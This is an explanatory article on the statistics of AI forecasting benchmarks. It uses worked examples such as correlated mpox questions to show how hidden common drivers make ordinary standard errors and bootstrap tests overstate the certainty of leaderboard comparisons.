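# Evaluating AI forecasting skill when questions share hidden common drivers

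## Forecast scores, calibration and sampling error

AI forecasting benchmarks test how well AI systems predict real events. The organisers ask each system a set of questions before anyone knows the answers, collect a probability for each, and later score the probabilities against what happened. They rank the systems on a leaderboard by average score over hundreds of questions, often alongside human forecasters. How well that average measures skill depends on the number of questions and on how much the questions depend on one another.

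In 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with Clade I mpox, a strain of the mpox virus, before 1 January 2025. Each country was a separate yes-or-no question, so an ordinary leaderboard would count them as 15 tests. But Metaculus expected the answers to be correlated, because either the virus would spread and many countries would report cases, or it would stay contained and most would report none. If the answers matched perfectly, all 15 questions would carry only as much information about forecasting skill as one. Countries do differ, so Metaculus judged the group to be worth between one question and 15. If the correlation is strong enough, the group may be worth closer to one or two.

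Here, the spread of the virus is a *hidden common driver*, meaning an event or condition that nobody scores but that affects the outcomes of several scored questions at once. Metaculus said that the most common practice is to treat such questions as independent, and warned that this can overstate the statistical significance of a result.

### Scoring a forecast

A *forecasting question* asks for the probability of a future event and later settles as yes or no, which is called its *resolution*. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

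Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true chance q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when f equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70% and 0.25 for an exaggerated forecast of 90%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper, because for the same event a forecast of 100% has a smaller expected difference (0.30) than the honest 70% (0.42).

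The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
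| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but a log score has no lower bound, so a single question can greatly change an average log score. In the 2024 tournament, one bot gave 1% to "Rockstar" winning a music award, while the median bot gave 62%. The question resolved yes, and the bot lost 383 points on Metaculus's scale, which multiplies differences in log scores by 100.

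Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. For example, a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but scores 51%.

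The index is not strictly proper, as its designers acknowledged in a correction. For a single question it reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster believes. The designers argue that the problem fades as questions accumulate, and show that with 10 independent questions the best strategy is already close to honest forecasting. They grant that many forecasting questions are not independent, but say ForecastBench covers so many subjects and time spans that "effectively the benchmark has many independent questions". They do not say how many, but the number does not affect the rankings, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before rescaling, and the rescaling preserves their order.

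### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events and 10 of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. If 20 happen, the forecasts were too low. Calibration can be judged only across many forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not.

Good calibration does not make a forecaster useful. Take 100 questions of which 20 resolve yes, and three forecasters:

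| Forecaster | Forecasts | Well calibrated? | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on every question | Yes | 0.160 |
| B | 80% on 20 questions (16 happen), 5% on the other 80 (4 happen) | Yes | 0.070 |
| C | 60% on the same 20 questions, 30% on the other 80 | No | 0.128 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, because A's forecasts match the overall frequency without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Forecaster C does distinguish them, and scores better than A even though C's probabilities are miscalibrated.

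If a forecaster gives the same probability f to a group of questions, and a fraction h of them resolve yes, the group's mean Brier score is (f − h)² + h(1 − h). The first term is the calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups, and it shrinks as the groups come closer to all yes or all no. Forecaster A has no calibration error but a great deal of remaining uncertainty. Because the mean Brier score combines the two, neither a good score nor good calibration guarantees the other.

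### The uncertainty in an average

Even a large benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included, and the events they cover could have turned out differently. Different questions or outcomes would have given a different average score. The *standard error* measures how much the average would typically vary as a result. The standard formula is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread around the mean) and N is the number of questions.

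Suppose a forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.15 over 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√100 = 0.02. A *95% interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, here from 0.11 to 0.19. If the formula's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true long-run average.

A second forecaster with a mean of 0.13 and the same spread would have an interval from 0.09 to 0.17. This overlaps heavily with the first forecaster's interval, but 100 questions may still be enough to tell the two apart. Comparing the intervals ignores the fact that both forecasters answered the same questions, some of which are hard for everyone. When an outcome that both rated at 10% happens, for example, both score 0.81, so that question doesn't help determine which forecaster is better.

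The remedy is to average the *paired score difference*, which is one forecaster's score minus the other's on the same question. The variance of this difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, so the more strongly the scores are correlated, the less noise remains. If the scores in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.09 and their average has a standard error of about 0.009. The 95% interval for the gap of 0.02 is then roughly 0.002 to 0.038. If the forecasters had answered two separate sets of 100 questions, the interval would have been about −0.04 to 0.08.

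The same evidence can be expressed as a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two forecasters were equally good. In the example, it is about 0.03 for the paired comparison and 0.48 for the unpaired one. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A two-sided p-value counts large gaps in either direction. A one-sided p-value counts only gaps in one direction chosen beforehand, and is half as large when the observed gap is in that direction, so a reader comparing two published p-values needs to know which kind each is. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish that the forecasters are equally good. Metaculus writes in its spring 2026 analysis that a gap too small to be significant "should not be confused with a tie", because there may be too little data to tell.

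The formulas above work best when scores follow a bell curve, and forecasting scores often do not. Metaculus found that its paired differences were fairly symmetrical but had fat tails, with more extreme values than a bell curve allows. The *bootstrap* avoids assuming any particular shape. In its ordinary form it works as follows:

1. Take the N paired differences and draw N of them at random with replacement, so that some questions appear twice or more and others not at all.
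2. Compute the average of the draw.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Read off the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Karger and colleagues bootstrapped differences in overall score to compare each model with the leading forecaster. Metaculus called a bot better than the human professionals only if it came out ahead in more than 97.5% of bootstrap resamples. Metaculus judged the bootstrap unreliable below about 10 scores. For example, a bot with five scores, all positive, will come out ahead in every resample, even if those scores were lucky.

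The standard error, the interval, the p-value and the ordinary bootstrap all assume that the questions are *independent*, meaning that a forecaster's lead on one question does not help predict their lead on another once general skill is accounted for. The variance of an average includes a variance term for each question and a covariance term for each pair. The formula s/√N sets all the covariances to zero. When they are positive, as they tend to be among questions with a common driver, the real standard error is larger than the formula gives, the interval is too narrow and the p-value is too small.

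The bootstrap makes the same assumption less visibly. It draws questions one at a time, so one resample may contain five mpox questions and another 25, but the outbreak takes the same course in both. Pairing removes the difficulty that two forecasters share, but it does not solve this problem. If one expected mpox to spread and the other expected it to stay contained, most of the 15 differences will favour the same forecaster for the same reason.

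Metaculus tried to allow for this in 2024 by giving related questions less weight. It then ran both a t-test, the standard test based on s/√N, and a bootstrap, and was reassured by their similar results. The agreement is good evidence that the fat tails did little harm, but not that the weights were right, because both methods used the same weights and otherwise treated each question as an independent draw. Metaculus acknowledged that its method does not capture the full covariance between questions.

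### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two benchmarks supply most of the public comparisons between AI systems and skilled human forecasters. ForecastBench is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies forecasting methods. It issues a new *forecasting round*, a set of questions with one due date for all forecasts, every two weeks. The original design had 1,000 questions a round, half of them combinations of two simpler questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the design in use since October 2025, which has 500 questions of two kinds:

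- **Dataset questions** (250 a round). Software generates these from templates and public data series on subjects such as armed conflict, economic indicators, share prices and Wikipedia records. One example asks whether the Philippines will see more riots in a given 30 days than its average over the previous year.
- **Market questions** (250 a round). These come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people are already forecasting the same events. One example asks whether US health authorities will report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before a given date.

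A market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question takes up to eight, which differ only in their resolution date (7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the forecasts are due). The number of scored forecasts can therefore be much larger than the number of questions. When Karger and colleagues compared people with models on 200 questions, they had 498 scored forecasts, 422 on dataset questions and 76 on market questions, because they counted dataset questions separately at each horizon up to 180 days. ForecastBench averages the scores for each kind of question separately and then takes the mean of the two averages, so each market forecast in that comparison carried more than five times the weight of a dataset forecast.

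ForecastBench also has difficulty pairing human and AI scores. Its main human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark, points out that 39 of them forecast once, in July 2024, and that newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. Instead of using paired differences, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the raw Brier score. For market questions on its main leaderboard, that estimate is the Brier score of the market price. The comparison is only as good as these difficulty estimates. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

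Metaculus's FutureEval uses direct pairing. Developers enter forecasting bots in a seasonal tournament, and a team of 10 professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on its platform, answers a random sample of the same questions. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the bots were scored on 297 questions, of which the professionals answered 99. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) again compares 10 professionals with a team of the top 10 bots.

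Metaculus picks the bot team by its results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions cannot decide who is on the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score on a question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability). If the bots give 80% and the professionals 60%, the bots gain about 29 points on a yes. On a no, the formula uses the probabilities of no, 20% and 40%, and the bots lose about 69 points. Some of the bot-only questions have reduced weights to account for related outcomes. The shared questions all have a weight of 1, so the comparison between bots and professionals is not adjusted for related outcomes.

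Both benchmarks rank forecasters by accuracy, not calibration. ForecastBench orders its leaderboard by adjusted Brier scores and FutureEval by differences in log scores. Metaculus presents FutureEval as a guide to how far people can trust an AI system's statement that an event is likely, or that a risk is small enough to ignore. That trust depends largely on calibration, which a high place on either leaderboard does not establish.

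## How one hidden event links the scores of many questions

A model with a single hidden common driver shows how wrong it can be to assume independence, and why the size of the error depends on the forecasts as well as the events.

### A model with one driver

Suppose a hidden event happens with probability c. Question i resolves yes with probability aᵢ if the event happens and bᵢ if it does not. Nothing else connects the questions, so they are independent once we know whether the event happened.

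Let yᵢ be 1 if question i resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. The covariance of two outcomes is the probability that both are yes, minus the product of their separate probabilities:

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = [c aᵢaⱼ + (1 − c) bᵢbⱼ] − [c aᵢ + (1 − c) bᵢ] × [c aⱼ + (1 − c) bⱼ]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = c(1 − c)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ).

The factor c(1 − c) measures uncertainty about the driver. It is largest when c is 50% and zero when the driver's outcome is already known. An election held before the forecasts are due therefore creates no dependence, even if it strongly affects the questions. The factor aᵢ − bᵢ measures how strongly question i responds to the driver.

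If two questions respond to the same event in opposite directions, their covariance is negative. Karger and colleagues give the example of a US recession and a record high for the S&P 500 share index, which are strongly linked because a recession makes a record high less likely. They expect a record high to be independent of a Spanish victory in the next men's World Cup.

Banks use the same kind of model for loans that may default together in a downturn. Ansari and Lütkebohmert (2024), in *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk*, allow the driver to take any value on a scale, such as the level of a market index; a yes-or-no driver is the simplest case. They show that if a higher value makes every default more likely, no two defaults can be negatively correlated. Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2022) note in *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*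 that when all the loans have the same chance of default, the covariance of any two defaults equals the variance of that chance as the driver changes.

### From outcomes to score differences

Correlated outcomes do not always make a comparison between two forecasters less certain. Let p be forecaster A's probability and q forecaster B's. The paired difference in their Brier scores is

d = (p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y),

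which is positive when B did better. The forecasts are fixed before the outcome is known, so only y is random, and a change from no to yes moves d by −2(p − q). For two questions, it follows that

Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ) = 4(pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ).

If the forecasters agree on either question, the covariance of their score differences is zero. If they disagree on both, its sign depends on which way they disagree. Suppose A is more optimistic about the economy than B, and so gives a higher probability to a stock market record and a lower one to a recession. These disagreements have opposite signs, but the economy also affects the two questions in opposite directions, so the covariance is positive and a boom would help A on both.

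In the one-driver model, the driver adds 4c(1 − c)T² to the variance of the average difference over N questions, where T is the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ). T is large when one forecaster consistently leans towards the driver happening and the other leans against it. It is near zero when their disagreements cancel across questions. Adding more questions does not reduce this part of the uncertainty if T stays the same.

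Pairing A's and B's scores on each question makes the differences small when their forecasts are close, but it does not make the differences independent. Each difference is a straight-line function of one question's outcome, so the correlation between two differences is exactly as strong as the correlation between the two outcomes, though its sign may be reversed. If A and B disagree by one percentage point on every question instead of 20, the gap and its standard error both shrink, but the ordinary formula understates the standard error by the same factor as it does at 20 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, Miller (2024) recommends pairing but gives a separate formula for paired differences on related questions.

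The same reasoning applies to log scores, but disagreement is measured in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If a question's outcome changes from no to yes, the difference between two forecasters' log scores changes by the gap between their log-odds. On Metaculus's scale, that is 135 points for forecasts of 30% and 10%, and 165 points for forecasts of 5% and 1%. Under the Brier score, the second disagreement would have a fifth of the effect of the first. A group of related questions about unlikely events can therefore add far more noise to a log-score leaderboard than to a Brier-score one.

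### The mpox questions worked through

For the 15 mpox questions, suppose for illustration that the virus spreads widely with probability 0.2. Each country confirms a case with probability 0.8 if it spreads widely and 0.05 if it doesn't. Each country's overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, and the covariance between two countries is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.09. Dividing by the variance of a single outcome, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.56.

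Forecaster A says 30% for every country and forecaster B says 10%. Both are ten points from the true probability of 20%, so both have an expected Brier score of 0.17. B scores 0.08 better than A on each country without a case, and A scores 0.32 better than B on each country with one.

The standard deviation of a single difference is 0.16, so the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.16/√15 = 0.041. The true variance of the average must also count the covariance between differences, which is 4 × 0.2² × 0.09 = 0.0144:

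(0.0256 + 14 × 0.0144) ÷ 15 = 0.0151

The square root of the true variance gives a standard error of 0.123, three times the ordinary figure. The true variance is almost nine times what the ordinary formula gives, a ratio statisticians call the design effect. With 1,000 countries instead of 15, the ordinary standard error would fall to 0.005, but the true one would still be 0.12.

An analyst who sees only the results would do even worse, because the outbreak takes only one of the two courses and the results give little evidence of the other. The table shows what an ordinary t-test would typically find in each case. The t value is the average difference divided by its estimated standard error. With 15 questions, a t value above about 2.1 or below about -2.1 counts as significant.

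| | Virus contained | Virus spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected number of countries with a case | 0.75 | 12 |
| Expected average difference (A minus B) | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Ordinary standard error | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| t | 2.7 | −5.8 |
| Apparent winner | B | A |

The t value of 2.7 comes from the expected average and spread, but the actual value depends on how many countries report a case. If the virus is contained, there is a 46% chance that no country reports one and a 37% chance that exactly one does. With no cases, all 15 differences are +0.08, so the estimated standard error is zero and B scores better in every bootstrap resample. With one country reporting a case, the t value is 2.0, just short of significance.

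Across both courses of the outbreak, the t-test shows a significant difference between the forecasters about 57% of the time, even though they are equally good. If the 15 outcomes were independent, each with a 20% chance, it would do so about 4% of the time.

Now suppose A forecasts 30% for eight countries and 10% for the other seven, while B does the reverse. The outcomes are as correlated as before, but a wide outbreak helps A on eight questions and B on seven. The true standard error falls to 0.028, below the ordinary estimate of 0.041, so the ordinary test is too cautious.

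The model's yes-or-no driver simplifies the real outbreak. ECDC's *Weekly Communicable Disease Threats Report, Week 4* (2025), from the European Union's disease control agency, lists ten countries outside Africa with clade I cases by the end of 2024, seven of which had a single case. France and China reported their first cases in January 2025, after Metaculus's deadline. The epidemic in central and eastern Africa raised the chance of a case everywhere, but which countries had one, and when, depended on individual journeys. A driver with many possible levels would describe the outbreak better. It would still link the outcomes, and the formula for the covariance of score differences would not change.

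### Where dependence comes from in practice

**Repeated questions.** If a benchmark asks the same question twice with the same deadline, the outcomes are perfectly correlated. This happens when researchers score forecasts made at different times for the same market. In *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026), which uses prices in related markets to improve forecasts, the same market appears many times in the data, always with the same outcome.

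A question repeated with a later deadline is less closely tied to the original. In 2024 Metaculus asked about Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's net favourability ratings as of 1 September, then repeated the question for 1 October. Ratings usually change slowly, so the two answers are related. But if the September figure is out before the October forecasts are due, forecasters can use it, and only the change since then remains uncertain.

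**Several thresholds.** Metaculus turned numerical questions into yes-or-no questions for its bots, such as whether US GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. A yes at 4% guarantees a yes at 2%. If the chance of a yes is 30% at 4% and 60% at 2%, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the correlation is 0.53, about as high as in the mpox example. A forecaster who expects stronger growth than a rival will usually give higher probabilities at every threshold, so the effects of their disagreements on the scores tend to add up.

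Questions about rival outcomes are different. Suppose a benchmark has one question for each of 64 basketball teams, on whether that team will win the same championship. Exactly one question will resolve yes. If one forecaster gives every team 3% and another gives every team 1%, the difference between their total Brier scores is fixed before the first game, because it is the same whichever team wins. An ordinary standard error for that difference would still be above zero.

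ForecastBench's share-price questions ask whether a price will be higher on each of several resolution dates than on the day forecasts are due, so a price rise in the first week makes a higher price more likely on every later date. If daily price changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the outcomes at 90 and 180 days have a correlation of 0.5, and the outcomes at 7 and 30 days have a correlation of 0.32. The correlation is (2/π) × arcsin √(shorter horizon ÷ longer horizon), so it increases as the ratio of the two horizons approaches 1.

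Questions that share a cause can also resolve differently because their deadlines differ. The community forecast for Metaculus' *Will the US confirm Clade I mpox infections before October 1, 2024?* was 40%, and it resolved no. The first US case came in November, so the same question with a 1 January deadline would have resolved yes. The community forecast for Metaculus' *Will Zambia confirm Clade I mpox infections before October 1, 2024?* (2024) was 55%, and it also resolved no. Anyone who expected the virus to spread faster than it did was likely to score poorly on both October questions.

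Questions generated from templates about the same data series can be linked by logic as well as by events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) list ForecastBench's templates in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. One template on armed conflict asks whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as riots, than its recent monthly average. Another asks whether it will have more than ten times the sum of that average and one. A yes to the second question guarantees a yes to the first.

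Conflict questions made up 3,220 of the 6,435 in ForecastBench's original question bank, and share-price questions another 509. The benchmark draws equally from its sources, so conflict does not dominate a round to the same extent. But a round can still include many share-price questions, all affected by the same rise or fall in the market. A forecaster who is consistently more pessimistic than another about shares will score better or worse on most of these questions together, even though each company is a separate question with its own data.

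A single scheduled event, such as an election, a court ruling or a statistical release, can settle many questions on the same day. Metaculus notes that US presidential election results are highly correlated across states, which makes it hard to say which election model is best. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026), which compares the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, points out that several markets can depend on one economic data release.

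Such groups can make up most of a small dataset. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of Polymarket markets where inside information may matter, examines eight cases that cover 32 markets. Six of the markets depend on one event involving the US and Iran, and 12 on one involving the US and Venezuela, so more than half depend on two events. One analysis in the study treats all 32 as independent, though the study acknowledges that they are not. It reports that its qualitative finding still holds after a correction because the pattern appears in all eight cases.

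*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that groups yes-or-no markets by event. The number of markets per event varies greatly, so the events with the most markets would dominate a simple average over all markets.

Some drivers affect questions across different topics. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster answering political and economic questions about 2025 in September 2024, before the US presidential election. Many of the answers depend on who wins, and the forecaster could deliberately bet on one winner. The researchers also expect an event like the COVID-19 pandemic to affect virtually all questions of real-world relevance. In financial markets, *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* reports some of its largest gains from using related prices in markets on Bitcoin, Ether and the wider economy, which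 share broad drivers.

A driver shared by many questions can make a comparison of forecasters much less reliable, even if it affects each question only slightly. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of coins, each of which lands heads with probability 2/3 if a hidden coin came up heads and 1/3 if it came up tails. The correlation between any two coins is only 0.11. But if two forecasters disagree by the same amount and in the same direction on 100 such coins, the true standard error of their average score difference is about 3.5 times the one calculated by treating the coins as independent. That ratio is higher than for the 15 mpox questions, even though the correlation between those questions is five times as high.

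On a benchmark with varied topics, a single event is less likely to favor the same forecaster on most of the questions where two forecasters disagree. If neither foresaw a pandemic, their forecasts may differ for reasons unrelated to it, and much of its effect will cancel when their scores are compared. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when one forecaster has a general habit that scores well under the shock, such as giving higher probabilities to disruption or to the status quo.

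Two studies from September 2026 treat these links differently. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares AI models on Polymarket questions using paired Brier differences, with a bootstrap that resamples markets one at a time. By that method, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1 on about 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, a statistically significant difference. The study drew its full sample of 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 markets, so probably few were about exactly the same event. But questions about different events can still share broader drivers. About 178 of the 1,500 questions concern cryptocurrency, where prices often move together. If one model was consistently more bullish than the other on these questions, the bootstrap's confidence interval for the score difference is too narrow.

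Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, group 4,974 questions by event or data series into 4,119 clusters. That is about 1.2 questions per cluster, which suggests that close duplicates are a minor problem in their data. But the count depends on how they define a cluster. Two companies' share prices are different series, even though a market crash would move both.

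## Finding out which questions share a driver

Statisticians normally estimate a correlation from many pairs of observations, but two one-off events provide only one pair. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening. Their outcomes match half the time if the events are independent, and they always match if the events are perfectly correlated. A match is therefore only twice as likely under perfect correlation as under independence. A mismatch rules out perfect correlation, but it would still happen a quarter of the time if the correlation were 0.5.

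Testing hundreds of AI models on the same two questions does not solve this problem. Testing 300 models produces 300 pairs of scores, but all of them depend on the same two outcomes. The scores show whether models that gave a high probability to one event also gave a high probability to the other, but they provide no more information about the covariance of the outcomes than the two outcomes themselves do.

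Data from additional periods helps show which questions share a driver. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that differ in forecast dates as well as resolution dates, so that an event such as the 2024 US election is still in the future in only one of them. An organiser with a single set of questions needs other evidence of which ones are related.

### Fixed keys

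The simplest evidence that questions share a driver is the information stored with each one, such as its identifier, data series, resolution date or the event under which a prediction market lists it. A program puts questions with matching information into the same cluster. Anyone can reproduce the clusters, but they depend heavily on which information the researcher chooses to match.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to remove contradictions between related forecasts and tested it on ForecastBench. Some ForecastBench questions appear in several rounds, so the researchers randomly picked one round for each question and kept every resolution date within that round. This left 243 market forecasts and 1,344 dataset forecasts.

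Their bootstrap resamples whole clusters, but each cluster contains only one of these 1,587 forecasts, plus variants of it that a language model wrote, such as the opposite question. Two forecasts of the same share price with different resolution dates therefore fall into separate clusters and count as independent, so the p-value of 0.0012 for the improvement in Brier score is probably too small. Grouping by question and ignoring the resolution date would have kept these forecasts together.

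Grouping questions by key misses any link that the organiser did not record. On Kalshi, one listed event may contain several rival candidates or several thresholds for the same statistic. But Donald Trump's removal from office, his resignation and his early departure are listed as three separate events, even though removal or resignation would guarantee an early departure.

Questions can also share a date without sharing a driver. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions, generated by the forecasting company FutureSearch, that would all resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Many have the same 31 December deadline but little else in common.

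### Similar wording

A program can also compare the text of the questions. It turns each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups questions with similar embeddings.

Bosse and colleagues used this method to remove duplicates. Their algorithm grouped questions whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.85 (identical texts score 1), and a language model then checked each group for questions that asked the same thing. To check for remaining overlap, they sorted the 1,499 questions into 12 topics and had another model rate 15 random pairs from each topic. None of the 180 pairs were duplicates, though four differed only in details such as dates or thresholds. Another 50 had some overlap, and the other 126 had no person, place or event in common.

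These ratings show that the questions are about different things, but not that their outcomes are independent. Independence was one of the researchers' main goals, and they told the question-writing model to write questions that did not depend on a few common factors. Yet 121 of the questions concern diplomacy over the Gaza war and 61 concern Iran's nuclear programme. One Gaza question is whether at least 10 hostages will be released alive under a negotiated agreement, and another is how many aid trucks the UN will collect from the crossings in December. A ceasefire would make both the release and a higher truck count more likely.

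Two other pairs from the same set show how wording can mislead in each direction:

- **Similar wording, nearly independent outcomes.** One question asks whether the International Monetary Fund (IMF) will complete its second review of Pakistan's loan programme, and another asks whether it will complete its fifth review of Sri Lanka's. The questions are almost identical in form and cover the same dates. But each outcome depends mainly on whether that country has met its own conditions.
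- **Different wording, common driver.** One question asks whether at least three US states will pay to keep national parks open during a federal government shutdown. Another asks whether coal's share of US electricity generation in October will reach 16%, according to a federal statistical report. A long shutdown makes the first more likely and could delay the report that settles the second. When an expert checked 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand, one had no valid answer because the shutdown had stopped the collection of the data.

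Topics are also a poor substitute for drivers. The topic on hurricanes and extreme weather includes questions about the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes and the total energy of the Atlantic storm season, which all depend on how active that season is. It also includes a question about solar flares, which are unrelated to hurricanes.

The size of the groups can also change with the set of questions. In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) applied the same clustering procedure to eight monthly lists of Kalshi markets. It produced 41 groups from 6,880 markets in February, an average of 168 markets per group, and 89 groups from 6,077 markets in April, an average of 68.

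### Logical links and shared causes

A language model can look for relationships that a comparison of wording misses, and logical relationships are the easiest to check. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a 2025 study of Polymarket, asks a model to list every combination of outcomes that is possible across a set of markets. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers, and if any of the four is impossible, the questions are logically linked. Yuan and colleagues had a language model check the logical links in their clusters, then reviewed 150 of the groups it approved by hand and found no errors.

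But questions can be strongly dependent without any logical link. For example, a recession makes a record high for the stock market less likely, but all four combinations of yes and no answers are possible, so a purely logical test would miss the dependence.

To find shared causes, an organiser can give a language model two questions and ask which future event would change the probability of both, and in which direction. If the model names the event, a person can check the reasoning, and the organiser can put all the questions that depend on that event into one cluster.

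Capponi and colleagues use a similar method. They give a model up to ten markets at a time from the same text-based group and prompt it to pick out related pairs. For each pair, the model labels the outcomes as likely to be the same or different, rates the link's strength as low, medium or high, and gives a reason. It can also answer that no pairs are related. Across the eight months, it found 5,667 links, 766 of them negative.

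A missing link is weak evidence that two markets are independent, because most pairs were never in the same batch. In a group of 168 markets, for example, the model can compare each market with only the nine others in its batch of ten. It never compares markets from different groups, so it misses any driver that spans several topics.

Different models may also disagree about which questions share a driver. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of correlated errors in AI forecasts, had two models sort 568 questions into five categories such as economics and health, and the models agreed on 87.9% of them. That is good agreement, but naming a driver is harder than naming a broad subject. Two models that both label a question as economics can still disagree about which event will decide it. They can also agree because both have overlooked the same driver.

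### Price movements

Market prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the questions. If two markets often rise and fall together, traders are probably reacting to the same news. When prices are accurate probabilities, there is an exact connection between these movements and the outcomes:

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = expected value of Σₜ Δpᵢₜ Δpⱼₜ

Here Δpᵢₜ is the change in market i's price during period t, and the sum runs until both markets have settled. The formula holds because each outcome equals the starting price plus all later changes, and accurate prices do not move predictably, so changes in different periods are uncorrelated.

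If news arrives gradually, prices provide many small observations where the outcomes provide only one. But if the driver is an election that stays uncertain until the night of the vote, almost all of the price movement comes in a single jump, and prices add little information beyond the outcomes. An organiser who wants to fix the clusters before forecasts are due can use only earlier price movements, which may reflect different news.

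Capponi and colleagues used 30.3 million trades to test their model's links. They compared the price correlation of each linked pair with that of similar but unlinked markets from the same group, reversing the sign for negative links. Over three-hour periods, the correlation was 0.071 higher across all linked pairs and 0.107 higher for those with links of medium or high strength. Over daily periods, it was 0.033 higher across all linked pairs.

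These results are evidence that the model finds real relationships, but the differences are too small to show how strongly any one pair is related. The differences also vary with the method. The three-hour advantage fell to 0.026, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers included the first week of each month, which they had used to choose the unlinked markets. Only 301 of the 5,667 links had enough trading for the main three-hour test. Many benchmark questions, including half of those on ForecastBench, have no market.

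### Joint and conditional forecasts

Another approach is to ask forecasters how likely two events are to happen together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a stock market record, a 30% chance to a recession and a 2% chance to both. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 12%. The covariance is 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.10, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.45.

ForecastBench originally collected forecasts of this kind through its *combination questions*, which made up half of each 1,000-question round. Karger and colleagues paired two ordinary questions from the same source and asked for the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes. A pair of market questions required four forecasts, while a pair of dataset questions required 32 because each combination had eight resolution dates.

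The 500 ordinary questions in a round form 124,750 possible pairs, and the 500 combination questions covered about 0.4% of them. None paired questions from different sources. No human forecasters answered the combination questions, because the organisers wanted to reserve expensive expert time for ordinary questions.

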